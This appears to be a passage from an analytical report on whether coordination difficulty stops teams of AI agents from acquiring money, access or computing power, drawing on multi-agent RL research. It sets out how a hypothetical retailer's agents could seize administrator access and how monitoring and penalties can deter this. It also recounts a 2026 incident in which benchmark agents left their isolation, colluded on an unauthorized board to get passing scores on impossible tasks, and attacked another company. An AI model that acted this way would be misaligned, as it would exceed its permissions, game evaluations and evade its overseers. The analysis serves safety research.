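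In the climbing game, a critic that sees both actions doesn't steer the agents to two As, even though it can learn that this pair earns 11. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, if the critics are accurate, a central critic that uses the agents' histories changes each policy, on average, in exactly the same way as a separate critic for each agent would. The row agent's update can adjust only its own tendency to choose A, and whether choosing A more often raises the expected reward depends on what the column agent currently does. If the column agent chooses at random, the critic's 11 is averaged with −30 and 0.

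Lyu and colleagues ran each method 50 times on the climbing game. With either kind of critic, the agents settled on C and earned 5, whereas a single controller that chose both actions earned 11. The joint choice of C is not a local optimum, because the row agent could earn 6 by switching to B. The agents had most likely almost stopped exploring before they discovered this. A guarantee about where a method ends up in the long run is therefore little help in predicting where a particular training run will stop.

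The result is different when failed coordination carries no penalty. In another game from the same paper, two agents make breakfast. Cereal with milk earns a reward of 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn 0. Against a random partner, cereal averages 1.5 and pickles 0.5, so both kinds of critic lead the agents towards the best meal. The central critic's signal is noisier, because it values cereal at 3 or 0 depending on whether the partner pours milk or vodka.

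Some central critics take the hidden state of the environment as input instead of the agents' histories. Lyu and colleagues show that this can bias training, particularly in tasks where agents must gather information before they act. A critic that is already given the state assigns no value to finding it out. A team trained this way may learn to gather too little information, which would also discourage one mild form of acquisition. But on most of the larger benchmarks, Lyu and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the critics, partly because many popular benchmarks hide little from the agents.

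### Ways around the bias

An agent can avoid relative overgeneralization by being optimistic about its partner. If the row agent judges each action by the best reward it has ever produced, it values A at 11, B at 7 and C at 5. The column agent's values are 11, 7 and 6, so both choose A. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) adds optimism to a standard training method, which then reaches 11 in the climbing game. Without optimism, the same method ends at a local optimum.

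Optimism can fail when several outcomes are equally good. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, the agents receive a reward of 10 if both choose A or both choose C, and 2 if both choose B. If one chooses A and the other C, they receive a penalty. Two purely optimistic agents assign the same value to A and C but can't predict which one the partner will pick. Claus and Boutilier got better results by weighting each action's best reward by how likely the partner was to choose the matching action. In a preliminary test, agents that did this reached one of the best outcomes every time.

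*Negotiated Reasoning* (2023) describes another family of remedies, lenient learning, in which agents make allowances for bad past experiences. Shi and Liu instead train the agents on versions of the task with altered rewards, then transfer what they learned to the original task. The penalty game shows why this can work. With a partner who chooses at random, A earns more on average than B if the penalty is below 8. A developer could therefore start with a penalty of 5, let the agents settle on A, and then raise it to 100.

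Letting agents act in turn may be the simplest remedy for language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes teams in which each agent reads what earlier agents have written before it responds. If the column agent in the climbing game could see the row agent's choice, it would quickly learn to answer A with A. The row agent would then find that A leads to 11, B to 7 and C to 5. The retailer's agents could get their administrator access the same way if an approval still counted when it came a minute after the request.

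A single controller that chooses every action also avoids the problem, but it doesn't scale well. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested a network that estimated the value of every joint action in a larger version of the climbing game. The network could not learn the correct values in the training time available.

Developers have good commercial reasons to adopt such remedies. The bias that keeps the retailer's agents from working together to seize access would also keep them from timing a price cut to match a delivery. An owner who corrects the bias to improve that timing may unknowingly remove the protection against seizing access.

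### Trained teams in games

Before 2025, the main evidence that trained teams could coordinate came from games. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, describes a result from benchmarks based on the strategy game StarCraft. Agents that shared network parameters but were trained separately on a shared team reward did as well as agents trained with more elaborate methods, which try to estimate how much each agent contributed.

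Agents that share parameters all use one network and learn from one another's experience. This doesn't remove the bias in the climbing game, where C has the best average payoff for both agents. The StarCraft results suggest instead that many team tasks penalize partial cooperation less harshly than the climbing game does.

A 2019 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, in which teams were trained to play hide-and-seek, is closer to the question of power. The agents learned to divide the work between them. Lyu and colleagues describe the agents' tool use as emergent, meaning that it arose without a reward for it. Taking control of useful objects to win is a small case of instrumental behaviour. But it happened in a simulated game against an opposing team, so it is weak evidence about whether business agents would seek access or money.

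Later work shows how much the right messages can help. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a program that determined what game-playing agents told one another. In one StarCraft task, a scout could see the enemy and ten other units had to converge on it. The first version of the program sent the enemy's position relative to the scout, which didn't help units that couldn't locate the scout. After two rounds of feedback, the messages also included a common reference point and the identities of visible teammates. Across the paper's communication tasks, the average win rate rose from 68.5% with the first version to 82.9% with the last.

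Bae and colleagues also tested the method in five-against-five battles with randomly varied units and positions. The table gives win rates after three million training steps, averaged over five runs. The methods in all four rows train the agents centrally and have them act separately, but the third also lets them see the full state while they play.

| What the agents receive during play | Terran battles | Protoss battles | Zerg battles |
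|---|---|---|---|
| their own observations only | 61.7% | 48.4% | 34.8% |
| everyone's observations | 18.4% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| the full state | 64.8% | 56.4% | 40.1% |
| messages designed by a language model | 67.9% | 58.0% | 42.2% |

Sharing every observation hurt these learners badly, presumably because it gave them too much irrelevant detail to learn from, whereas extra information cannot hurt a team that plans optimally. The learners did slightly better with the designed messages than with the full state, but the differences were about as small as the variation between runs.

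None of these teams computed an optimal joint policy, but all of them won more than a third of their battles, except the teams that shared every observation. The battles test how well agents coordinate, not whether they acquire resources. Bae and colleagues also used a foraging game, in which agents had to cooperate to collect fruit, and their method performed nearly as well as agents that could see everything. But collecting fruit is the goal of that game, so the result doesn't show that agents gather resources as a means to other ends.

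### Language models trained as a team

Researchers have recently begun to train language-model agents together. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, trained pairs of agents built from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They modeled the tasks as Dec-POMDPs and used a central critic during training.

In a Minecraft task, two agents had four turns to collect target amounts of wood, stone and iron. One agent could harvest only wood, the other only stone and iron, and each saw only the nearby part of the map. An agent that found something it couldn't harvest had to tell its partner. In another task, the agents started on opposite sides of a gap and had to build a bridge between them, avoiding false supports that carried large penalties.

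Two further tasks divided permissions between the agents. In one, an inspector could read a phone's contacts, messages and settings, and its partner could change them. In the other, an explorer could only read a file system, and an editor could only alter it. The editor could move or delete a file only if it had learned the file's location on an earlier turn.

Chen, Liu and Amato compared these teams with untrained agents and with a single trained agent. They also tested a version with a small extra network that helped each agent keep track of the task and predict what kind of action its partner would take. The table gives the average success rates over five training runs.

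| Task | Untrained agents | Single trained agent | Jointly trained team | Team with extra network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gathering resources | 0% | 70.1% | 78.4% | 92.8% |
| building a bridge | 0% | 30.1% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| changing a phone's data and settings | 33.3% | 55.8% | 59.2% | 77.5% |
| editing files | 53.8% | 66.9% | 58.9% | 73.0% |

Joint training turned a team that never completed the Minecraft tasks into one that usually did. But it didn't always make a team better than one agent. The plain team lost to the single agent at editing files, where the explorer and editor had to work in sequence. The tests were also small, with seven evaluation maps for the resource task, three for the bridge task, and no more than four turns in any task.

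In the resource task, the developers rewarded gathering directly. The reward was 8 times the increase in the fraction of the target collected, plus 7 for completing it, with small bonuses for useful messages and a small penalty for wasted attempts. The experiment therefore shows that a team can learn to acquire resources together when rewarded for doing so. To test for instrumental convergence, one would have to reward something else, such as a finished house, and see whether the agents gathered more resources than they needed for it.

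The reward also made coordination easier. Each piece of wood earned a reward whether or not the partner found any iron, so the agents didn't have to get the whole joint plan right before they earned anything. Rewarding partial progress therefore removes much of the bias against joint plans, at least for plans whose early steps count as progress.

A common safety measure is to split read and write permissions so that no agent can do damage alone. In the file-editing task, the version with the extra network reached 73%, so agents can learn to pass information across such a split when their task requires it. The split still gives the owner a message to monitor and slows the team down, but training can reduce the delay.

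Other methods reward communication itself. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that the final outcome gives little feedback on the value of any one message. They score a message by how much it reduces the team's surprise at the right answer. This surprise is the sum of −log p over the agents, where p is the probability of that answer given an agent's evidence. For example, a message that raises one agent's p from 25% to 50% reduces the team's surprise by log 2.

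They trained three small models this way and tested them on seven collaboration tasks that weren't part of the training. Their method had the highest overall score. If skill at sharing information carries over to new tasks, a team could use it to pursue a route to power that it never practised in training, though the tests didn't cover this.

Larger systems have also started to use team rewards. *Avalon-M1* reports that DeepSeek trained its V4.1 Flash model with the team's outcome reward plus a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay. Other developers train only the agent that makes the plan. Avalon-M1's own method gives every agent the same collective reward and lets the agents learn their roles.

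### What the biases discourage

Learned teams are least likely to find a form of acquisition that has all the features of the climbing game: several members must act at once, none can see what the others have chosen, a partial attempt is penalized, and no reward arrives until the whole plan succeeds. Taking over the retailer's accounts might be like this if three agents had to act within seconds of one another and any lone attempt locked them all out. An owner can make such a plan harder to learn by requiring several approvals, keeping them secret until all are in, and penalizing failed attempts heavily.

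Most ordinary acquisition lacks these features. One agent can ask for a higher spending limit without help, or save a password in the shared log without knowing who will need it. Server space is useful in small amounts, so a team that rents a little more each week benefits each time. In such cases the average reward with an unpredictable partner is about as high as the reward with a well-coordinated one, so relative overgeneralization does not steer the learners away from acquisition.

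The bias can even favour acquiring extra resources when they make up for poor coordination. Suppose two of the retailer's agents need a server at irregular times. Each can rent its own, or they can share one if both follow the morning schedule or both follow the evening schedule. Sharing on the same schedule saves rent and earns the team 10, but conflicting schedules crash the server and cost the team 10. Renting separate servers earns 5. If one agent rents its own server and the other uses the shared one alone, the team earns 4.

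An agent with a random partner averages 1.3 from either schedule for sharing a server and 4.3 from renting a separate one. Both agents will therefore tend to rent, and once they do, neither can do better by changing alone. A team that fails to find the optimal joint policy ends up with two servers instead of one.

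## How hard it is for a team to find a resource-acquiring strategy

The two agents that each rented a server missed the best joint policy, which was to share one, and so had more than they needed. Step 4 of the argument leaves out such cases. A team can fail to find the best joint policy and still find a decent plan that begins by gaining money, computing capacity, access or time. If such plans are easy to find, the difficulty of finding the best policy offers little protection.

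### Two searches

In *Computational Complexity of Planning*, Helmert and Röger (2025) draw a similar distinction between whether a task has any plan at all and whether it has one with a cost of at most K. Suppose a truck must deliver 30 parcels. Delivering them one at a time works as long as roads connect all the addresses and the fuel lasts. Finding the shortest route is a form of the travelling-salesman problem, for which nobody knows a fast method that always works. According to *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*, in many planning domains it takes polynomial time to decide whether a plan exists, but deciding whether there is one with at most a given number of actions is NP-complete.

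A team might search for the joint policy with the highest expected reward, or for any joint policy that starts by gaining a resource and earns more than going straight to the task would.

Complexity theory doesn't guarantee that the second search is easier. The tiling game from the hardness proof can be modified so that one agent first chooses whether to pick up a key. Without the key, the team doesn't play and receives a penalty so small that a single wrong answer in the game would lower its reward more. Picking up the key is then better only if the agents know a perfect tiling, so finding a policy that picks up the key and benefits from it is as hard as any problem in NEXP. An argument that the second search is easier therefore has to depend on what real resources are like.

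### Resources in a formal model

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a single agent in a world made up of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it puts into a region determines what it can do there. Resources include anything that makes new actions possible, such as technology. The agent's actions can use up resources or produce new ones. At the end, the agent scores the state of each region and adds up the scores.

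Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it produces something new and eventually gives back the resources it uses. For example, solar panels take energy to make but later return more. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, a cheap lunch there needs only spare resources, and the resources it produces would allow a better plan elsewhere than any possible without them. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region.

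Another theorem covers agents that care about the region, but less than they care about what its resources would gain them elsewhere. For example, an agent's best score elsewhere might be 10 without the region's resources and 13 with them. Every optimal strategy would then take the resources if the region's own state could change the agent's score by less than 3. The retailer's team might treat another department's unused cloud credits this way, because the owner scores the team by profit and not by what that department has left.

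These theorems are about optimal strategies, so a defender of the intractability argument can object to them just as to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. Benson-Tilsen and Soares anticipate this objection, writing that exact maximization is intractable in any realistic environment and that their model "may have little bearing" on what bounded algorithms can find.

But the lemma behind the theorems applies to any workable plan, optimal or not, that gains nothing from a region the agent doesn't care about. Adding a cheap lunch there, using spare resources, keeps the plan workable and yields at least as much reward. A planner can therefore add an acquisition to its existing plan without solving the rest of the problem again. The addition raises the reward only if the planner finds a use for the resources it gains.

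The search for a resource-acquiring strategy can be short. In a toy world that Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits, and the agent earns reward for every 1 in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit anywhere, which ruins the bit and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If one region is worthless to the agent and there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits or all but one. But each gain takes only two moves, burning a worthless bit and then using the energy to turn a 0 into a 1 in a region the agent cares about. An agent that looked only two moves ahead could therefore strip most of the worthless region without computing an optimal strategy. It would never start if it looked only one move ahead, because burning a bit earns no reward by itself.

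The model has only one agent, but the two moves are easy to divide between agents. If one agent burns bits and another spends the energy, the team gains nothing until the second agent acts, but it doesn't lose anything either, because the energy stays available. In the climbing game, by contrast, the team can lose 30 if one agent plays its half of the best plan alone.

### Steps that many plans share

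A resource that serves many goals can also reduce how much a planner has to search. Suppose a planner has three possible actions at each step and a goal ten steps away. It has 59,049 sequences of actions to try. If it knows a useful midpoint five steps away, it can plan each half separately and try only 486. If 100 goals lie five steps beyond the same midpoint, it has to plan the first half only once. It then tries about 25,000 sequences for all the goals together, compared with 5.9 million without the midpoint. Administrator access could be such a midpoint for the retailer's agents.

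A midpoint helps a team most when every agent can see that the team has reached it. If a new spending limit appears in the shared log, all three agents know how far the team has got, whatever each of them did to get there. A password that only one agent knows doesn't simplify the others' planning until that agent shares it.

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2022) models a planner that chooses its subgoals to maximize the reward from the task minus the expected time spent planning. Such a planner may prefer a subgoal it already knows how to reach, even if the resulting plan is somewhat worse. Likewise, if asking for a larger budget has worked before, a team that finds planning difficult has a reason to ask again before it looks for a cleverer way to use the budget it has.

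In reinforcement learning, an option is a reusable piece of behaviour made up of a policy, the states where it can start, and a rule for when it stops. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) reports that options chosen to speed up planning on a set of training tasks also reduced the computation needed to find near-optimal plans on new tasks. The new tasks were similar to the training tasks, so the result doesn't show how much the options would help on less similar ones.

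Someone still has to find the reusable steps, or "options", and defenders of the intractability argument can cite a proof that this is hard. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) prove that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of options that lets a standard planning method, which makes repeated passes over all the states, finish within a given number of passes. This holds even if every action's result is certain, and also if the options must serve many tasks. In the general case, roughly speaking, no fast method can guarantee a set much smaller than the trivial one that contains every candidate, given a standard assumption in complexity theory.

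The proof uses the set-cover problem, which is to find the fewest groups that together include everyone. For example, an owner might want the fewest permissions that together make 50 tasks easier. Finding the smallest such set is hard, but repeatedly choosing the permission that helps with the most remaining tasks works fairly well. When each action has only one possible result, Jinnai and colleagues use a similar set-cover approximation to get within a factor of the optimum that grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

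This rule first selects the permission with the widest use. So a team may quickly find a very useful set of reusable steps even though choosing the best set is hard. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a thesis that includes this work, reports that in simple experiments the approximate methods found options that sped up planning nearly as much as the best ones.

The defender can reply that these approximate methods take more computation than solving the original task, as Jinnai and colleagues point out. Reusable steps therefore save a planner computation only if it can use them on many tasks, or if someone else has already found them.

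A language model can skip much of the search for a resource-acquiring strategy because people have already done it. Business books explain why a firm should secure credit before it needs it, and administrators' manuals list the permissions that control everything else. A model trained on such text doesn't have to discover by trial and error that money and credentials are useful. It may also know the usual procedure for getting them and only need to adapt it to the firm it works for. This advantage is plausible, but none of the work on options measures it. Human text also contains many warnings against taking things without permission, and the agents can't learn from a manual whether a particular owner will approve a request.

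An agent that has learned to acquire resources can even keep doing so when it is no longer useful. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Searching for a good plan would not have led to this behavior. Thorstad regards such cases as poor evidence about advanced systems, because the agents were very simple and any current language model can explain why collecting keys alone is a mistake.

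### An illustration with nine outcomes

Whether a team should acquire something first depends on how likely it is to succeed and what it can do afterwards. Tarsney does not work out how likely an agent is to seek power when the attempt could fail and leave it much worse off, leaving that to future research. He notes that such probabilities can be calculated if, for instance, the values of the outcomes are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The following illustration makes that assumption and is not an estimate for any real team.

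If the team acts at once, it brings about one particular outcome, worth 0.5 on average. If it first acquires a resource, it can aim for any of nine other outcomes, and the best of nine such values averages 0.9. The acquisition fails with probability q, which leaves the team with 0. After a successful acquisition, the team secures its intended outcome with probability s. Otherwise it ends up with one of the nine at random, which is worth 0.5 on average. The average value of acquiring first is therefore:

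(1 − q)(0.9s + 0.5(1 − s)) = (1 − q)(0.5 + 0.4s)

Acquiring first pays on average if this is more than 0.5.

| Chance of securing the intended outcome (s) | Average value after a successful acquisition | Acquiring pays if the chance of failure (q) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 44% |
| 75% | 0.8 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 29% |
| 25% | 0.6 | 17% |
| 0% | 0.5 | never pays |

A team with s = 50% is far from optimal, since half the time it misses its aim and gets a random outcome. It still does better by acquiring the resource first if the attempt fails less than 29% of the time. Poor coordination after acquiring the resource reduces the benefit, but eliminates it only if the team has no control over which of the nine outcomes it gets.

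The same formula also gives the share of goals for which acquiring is the better choice, because the value of acting at once is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With s = 1 and q = 0.2, for example, acquiring is worth 0.72 on average, so it is the better choice for the 72% of goals where acting at once is worth less than that.

### When one agent is enough

Now suppose that s = 1 and that two agents are involved in the acquisition, each doing its part with probability p, independently of the other. If both parts are necessary, the attempt succeeds with probability p², and acquiring the resource is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.75. If either agent can get the resource alone, the attempt succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and p only needs to be above about 0.33. The table extends the calculation to other team sizes.

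| Agents who try | Reliability needed if all must succeed | Reliability needed if one success is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.08 |

At p = 0.6, a plan that needs both agents is worth about 0.32, well below the 0.5 from acting at once. A plan that needs either agent is worth about 0.76. Coordination difficulty therefore protects people much more from acquisitions that need several agents to act together than from those that one agent can carry out or several can attempt separately. Adding members makes a plan less attractive if all of them must succeed, but more attractive if any one of them is enough. Step 4 is somewhat persuasive for a takeover of the retailer's accounts that needs all three agents at once, but barely persuasive for a request that any of them could make.

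The gap narrows if the agents' failures are related. Copies of one model that read the same misleading log entry may all make the same mistake. If two agents always succeed or fail together, they do no better or worse than one agent, and the threshold is 0.56 in both columns.

The difficulty of finding a plan also depends on how closely the agents must coordinate to carry it out. Brafman and Domshlak show in *From One to Many* that the extra computation needed to plan for a team, rather than for each member separately, grows exponentially with only two quantities. The first is a measure of how tangled the dependencies between the agents are. The second is the largest number of coordination points that any one agent needs, where a coordination point is an action that may affect other agents or depend on them. In a delivery team, picking up a parcel that another truck has dropped off is a coordination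 point, but driving between stops is not.

Their method searches over the coordination points and lets each agent fill in its private actions between them. Suppose an agent in a three-member team can choose among five actions that involve the others. With one coordination point, the method must consider about 15 combinations of action and time for that agent. With two, it must consider up to 900, and with four, about 13 million. If the two quantities stay fixed, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of agents and the length of their plans. *On the complexity of planning for agent teams* (2013), the journal version, applies the same idea to single-agent problems by splitting them into parts and treating the parts as a team.

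If the pricing agent files a request for more money and the purchasing agent approves it, each needs only one coordination point, however long it spends preparing. But Brafman and Domshlak assume that actions have predictable results, that the agents have complete information, and that a central planner can write everyone's plan. This problem is easier than a Dec-POMDP, and a single handover could still be hard to plan if each agent has private information that the other needs. Allen and Zilberstein's finding that planning becomes easier when members' tasks have few links suggests that needing little coordination also helps some teams with partial views.

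### What can make acquisition hard or unprofitable

Some valuable resources require a long chain of steps that earn nothing until the last one. Suppose an agent must take five particular actions in a row and has ten to choose from each time. There are 100,000 possible sequences, and if the agent can't tell whether it is getting closer, it may have to try most of them. If each correct step brought a visible sign of progress, it would need at most 50 tries. Learning algorithms that never left the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge had no such signs to guide them. A written procedure can help a language model through such a chain, but only if the procedure matches the system the model is using.

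Long chains also fail more often. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and any failure ends the attempt, trying to acquire the resource in the nine-outcome example is worthwhile for chains of up to five steps but not for six. A team of capable agents could therefore know how to acquire a resource and still be right not to try.

Owners can make acquiring resources less attractive by how they respond to a failed attempt. The example assumes that failure leaves the team with 0. If the team could instead fall back on acting at once, and lost nothing by trying, any chance of success would make acquisition worth attempting. Similarly, an employee who can request a larger budget every week without annoying anyone has little reason not to, but if the owner will shut the project down after the first improper request, the employee needs to be fairly confident of success before asking.

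Penalties for failure also remove much of the advantage of having several agents try. If any failed attempt sets off an alarm that cancels the whole project, two agents who try must both succeed, even though one success would have been enough to get the resource. The team does better if only one agent tries, which raises the required reliability from 0.33 to 0.56. If the owner also discovers and reverses 30% of successful acquisitions, leaving the team with 0 in those cases, the required reliability rises to 0.79. Monitoring can therefore protect against loosely joined strategies, even though the difficulty of coordination mostly doesn't.

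Resistance also affects how a team acquires resources. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades with others as long as trade brings in more than force would. They expect this to protect people only while the agent isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The retailer's team is far weaker than the firm, its bank and its suppliers, so its easiest way to get more money is probably to ask for it or earn it. These ways of getting money are easy to find, but they are also the easiest for the owner to see and refuse.

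The free radio offered to the two rescuers could not lower their best achievable score, because they could leave it switched off. Most resources are not free in this sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that acquiring real resources may take time, change the environment or provoke a response. In the nine-outcome example, a penalty of 0.4 for acquiring the resource would cancel the whole average gain even if the acquisition always succeeded.

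An extra option can hurt a team that plans poorly, even if the team doesn't have to use it. In the smallest five-step problem for two agents, each agent has about 2.1 billion possible policies. A third action raises that to about 6 × 10¹⁴. A new permission can therefore make the remaining problem harder to plan, much as the StarCraft teams of Bae and colleagues did worse when they saw everyone's observations.

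Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that agents with limited reasoning ability may have additional convergent goals, including more computing power. Intractability would then give a team another reason to acquire resources, because computing capacity helps with the planning itself. This applies only to planning methods that improve gradually as they run, such as the approximate ones that real teams use. Extra servers do little for exact planning, since in the same small problem with two actions, planning six steps by brute force takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ times as much computation as planning five.

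Many goals give agents no reason to acquire resources, because the agents can already achieve them directly. The illustration treats the direct outcome as a random draw, but owners usually give agents tasks they can do with their existing permissions. If the direct outcome is worth 0.95 and acquisition fails 10% of the time, acquiring cannot be worth more than 0.9, whatever the other nine outcomes are worth. An agent whose job is to correct a price list gains nothing from a bigger budget. But an agent told to raise profits as far as possible can nearly always use more money.

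Agents may decline a profitable acquisition even when it is easy to find. If taking a region's resources would raise their score elsewhere from 10 to 13, agents that valued leaving the region alone at more than 3 points would not take them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that powerful systems will not have such scruples by default, so designers would have to build them in. Thorstad is less worried about language models, which he thinks already show a good understanding of morality.

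## What coordinated AI agents have done so far

The retailer's team is hypothetical, and real teams may coordinate better or worse than simple models suggest. In experiments, language models often fail at very easy coordination problems. Yet in July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was running in separate tests organized themselves, divided up the work and attacked another company's systems.

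### Partners that cannot confer

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on nine small cooperative games. The partners could not talk or train together beforehand, which researchers call zero-shot coordination. Each game is a Dec-POMDP built around one difficulty, such as deciding which of two identical players should give way in a narrow tunnel.

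In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can give up 5 points to remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal and guess correctly, leaving the pair with 5. She can also signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, but the players have never agreed on what the light means. Either player can instead end the game for 1 point or less.

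If Bob reads the light as Alice intends with probability p and then guesses, signalling earns 20p − 10 on average. This is more than the 5 from removing the wall only if p is above 3/4. A stranger is as likely to read the light one way as the other, so p is 1/2 and Alice should remove the wall.

Many models signalled anyway, and pairs of different models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for the cat, which let it coordinate with a copy of itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini described its own reading of the light as the usual one, while GPT-5.2 described the opposite reading as natural.

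Shared training helps when it gives every copy the same habit, as it did for Gemini, but often it doesn't. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each had high failure rates in seven of the nine games even when playing with copies of themselves. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

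Hayler and colleagues also had five models write programs that each specified both players' policies. The two policies in a program usually worked well together, but policies from different programs often failed when paired, even if the same model had written both. Developers can avoid this problem by writing or training a whole team at once, but they can't be sure of avoiding it if they combine agents from several suppliers.

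These failures come from the lack of a shared convention, not from intractability. Anyone who could instruct both players would need only a moment to pick a meaning for the light and earn 10 points. A short written principle can partly make up for the missing convention. When Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid relying on arbitrary conventions, failure rates fell in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. In some games, though, the instruction led agents to keep choosing a safe option when they could have built up a convention as they played.

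More capable models were not reliably better at this. The small model Qwen3-14B correctly removed the wall, while much larger models did not. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2, but Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer.

One result weakens the case that poor learning offers protection. In a game where two standard methods of training teams get stuck at a local optimum, the language models reliably found the better strategy, which requires one player to make a move so odd that its partner can infer why. Agents that can reason from a description of a task don't need to find the right joint action by trial and error, as the learners in the climbing game did.

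### When agents talk

Free and accurate communication brings a team's planning problem closer to a single agent's. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) tested how much language models benefit from this in practice. They started two agents, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, in different rooms of a simulated house. Each agent kept a private record of what it had seen, and only the humanoid could clean, fill or switch on objects.

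The pair had to carry out instructions such as putting two toys together and then moving them to a shelf. Some pairs could not send messages, some had to give up an action to send one, and some could send messages without giving up an action. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 80 tasks. A conflict means that both agents chose the same action on the same object while planning at the same time.

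| Communication | Tasks completed | Decisions in conflict | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
| messages cost a turn | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| messages cost a turn, prompt encourages them | 47.1% | 0% | 4.2 |
| messages are free | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
| messages are free, prompt encourages them | 39.2% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

Talking to each other almost eliminated the pair's duplicated effort but made them less likely to finish the task. The same happened with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large when sending a message used up a turn. Across the three models, such dialogue reduced conflict by 41 to 93 percentage points and task success by 5 to 37 points.

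The content of the messages explains much of this. When sending a message used up a turn, about two-thirds of the objects the agents mentioned were ones neither had seen. The sender had either invented them or merely expected to find them. Only about 12% of mentions were of objects that the sender had seen and the receiver hadn't. In one episode, both agents wrongly came to believe they had finished a task. If we leave out the unseen objects, dialogue did bring the agents' pictures of the house closer together, as the theory predicts.

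These models date from 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to current agents. The silent pairs' results are more relevant to the intractability argument. These pairs coordinated very badly, choosing the same action at 94% of their joint decisions, but still completed 71% of the tasks. A team can therefore achieve its goal even while wasting most of its second member's effort.

### Groups that cannot correct themselves

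Larger groups have a different weakness. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied teams of open-weight models that answered questions or wrote code by debating for several rounds. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. In the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round, the group failed to recover from an error 94.9% of the time, and something went wrong in how it reached agreement 83.4% of the time.

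The high percentages don't by themselves show what caused the failures, because 91.2% of a sample of 500 successful debates also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%, but what happened next differed. The group stuck with a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, and agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones.

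Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became rarer, but the group more often overrode a minority that had the right answer. Teams of a single model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more trouble recovering from mistakes, perhaps because their members shared the same blind spots. Giving agents a search tool reduced failures far more than changing the team did, from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions.

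Researchers disagree about how easily developers could fix such problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes a 2025 study in which Cemri and colleagues examined how seven multi-agent systems performed on more than 200 tasks. Teams often did little better than single agents. About 42% of the failures came from how people had specified the system and 37% from misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better prompts would not be enough. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), however, reports that a simple fix helps. It examines pairs of models working on tasks that each could solve alone, and attributes failures to their conversations, in which agents don't establish common ground, ask questions or use the answers. If a simple fix does help, an owner who relies on poor coordination for safety could lose that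 protection through a small change to a prompt.

### The July 2026 incident

The largest known case of agents working together happened by accident. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

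From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own task and should have been isolated from the rest. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

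The board started on the evening of July 8 with one agent's request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They shared findings, asked each other for help and formed small teams with others who had the same task. Agents with impossible tasks also shared an interest in finding a general way to get a passing score, and finding one became the board's main project.

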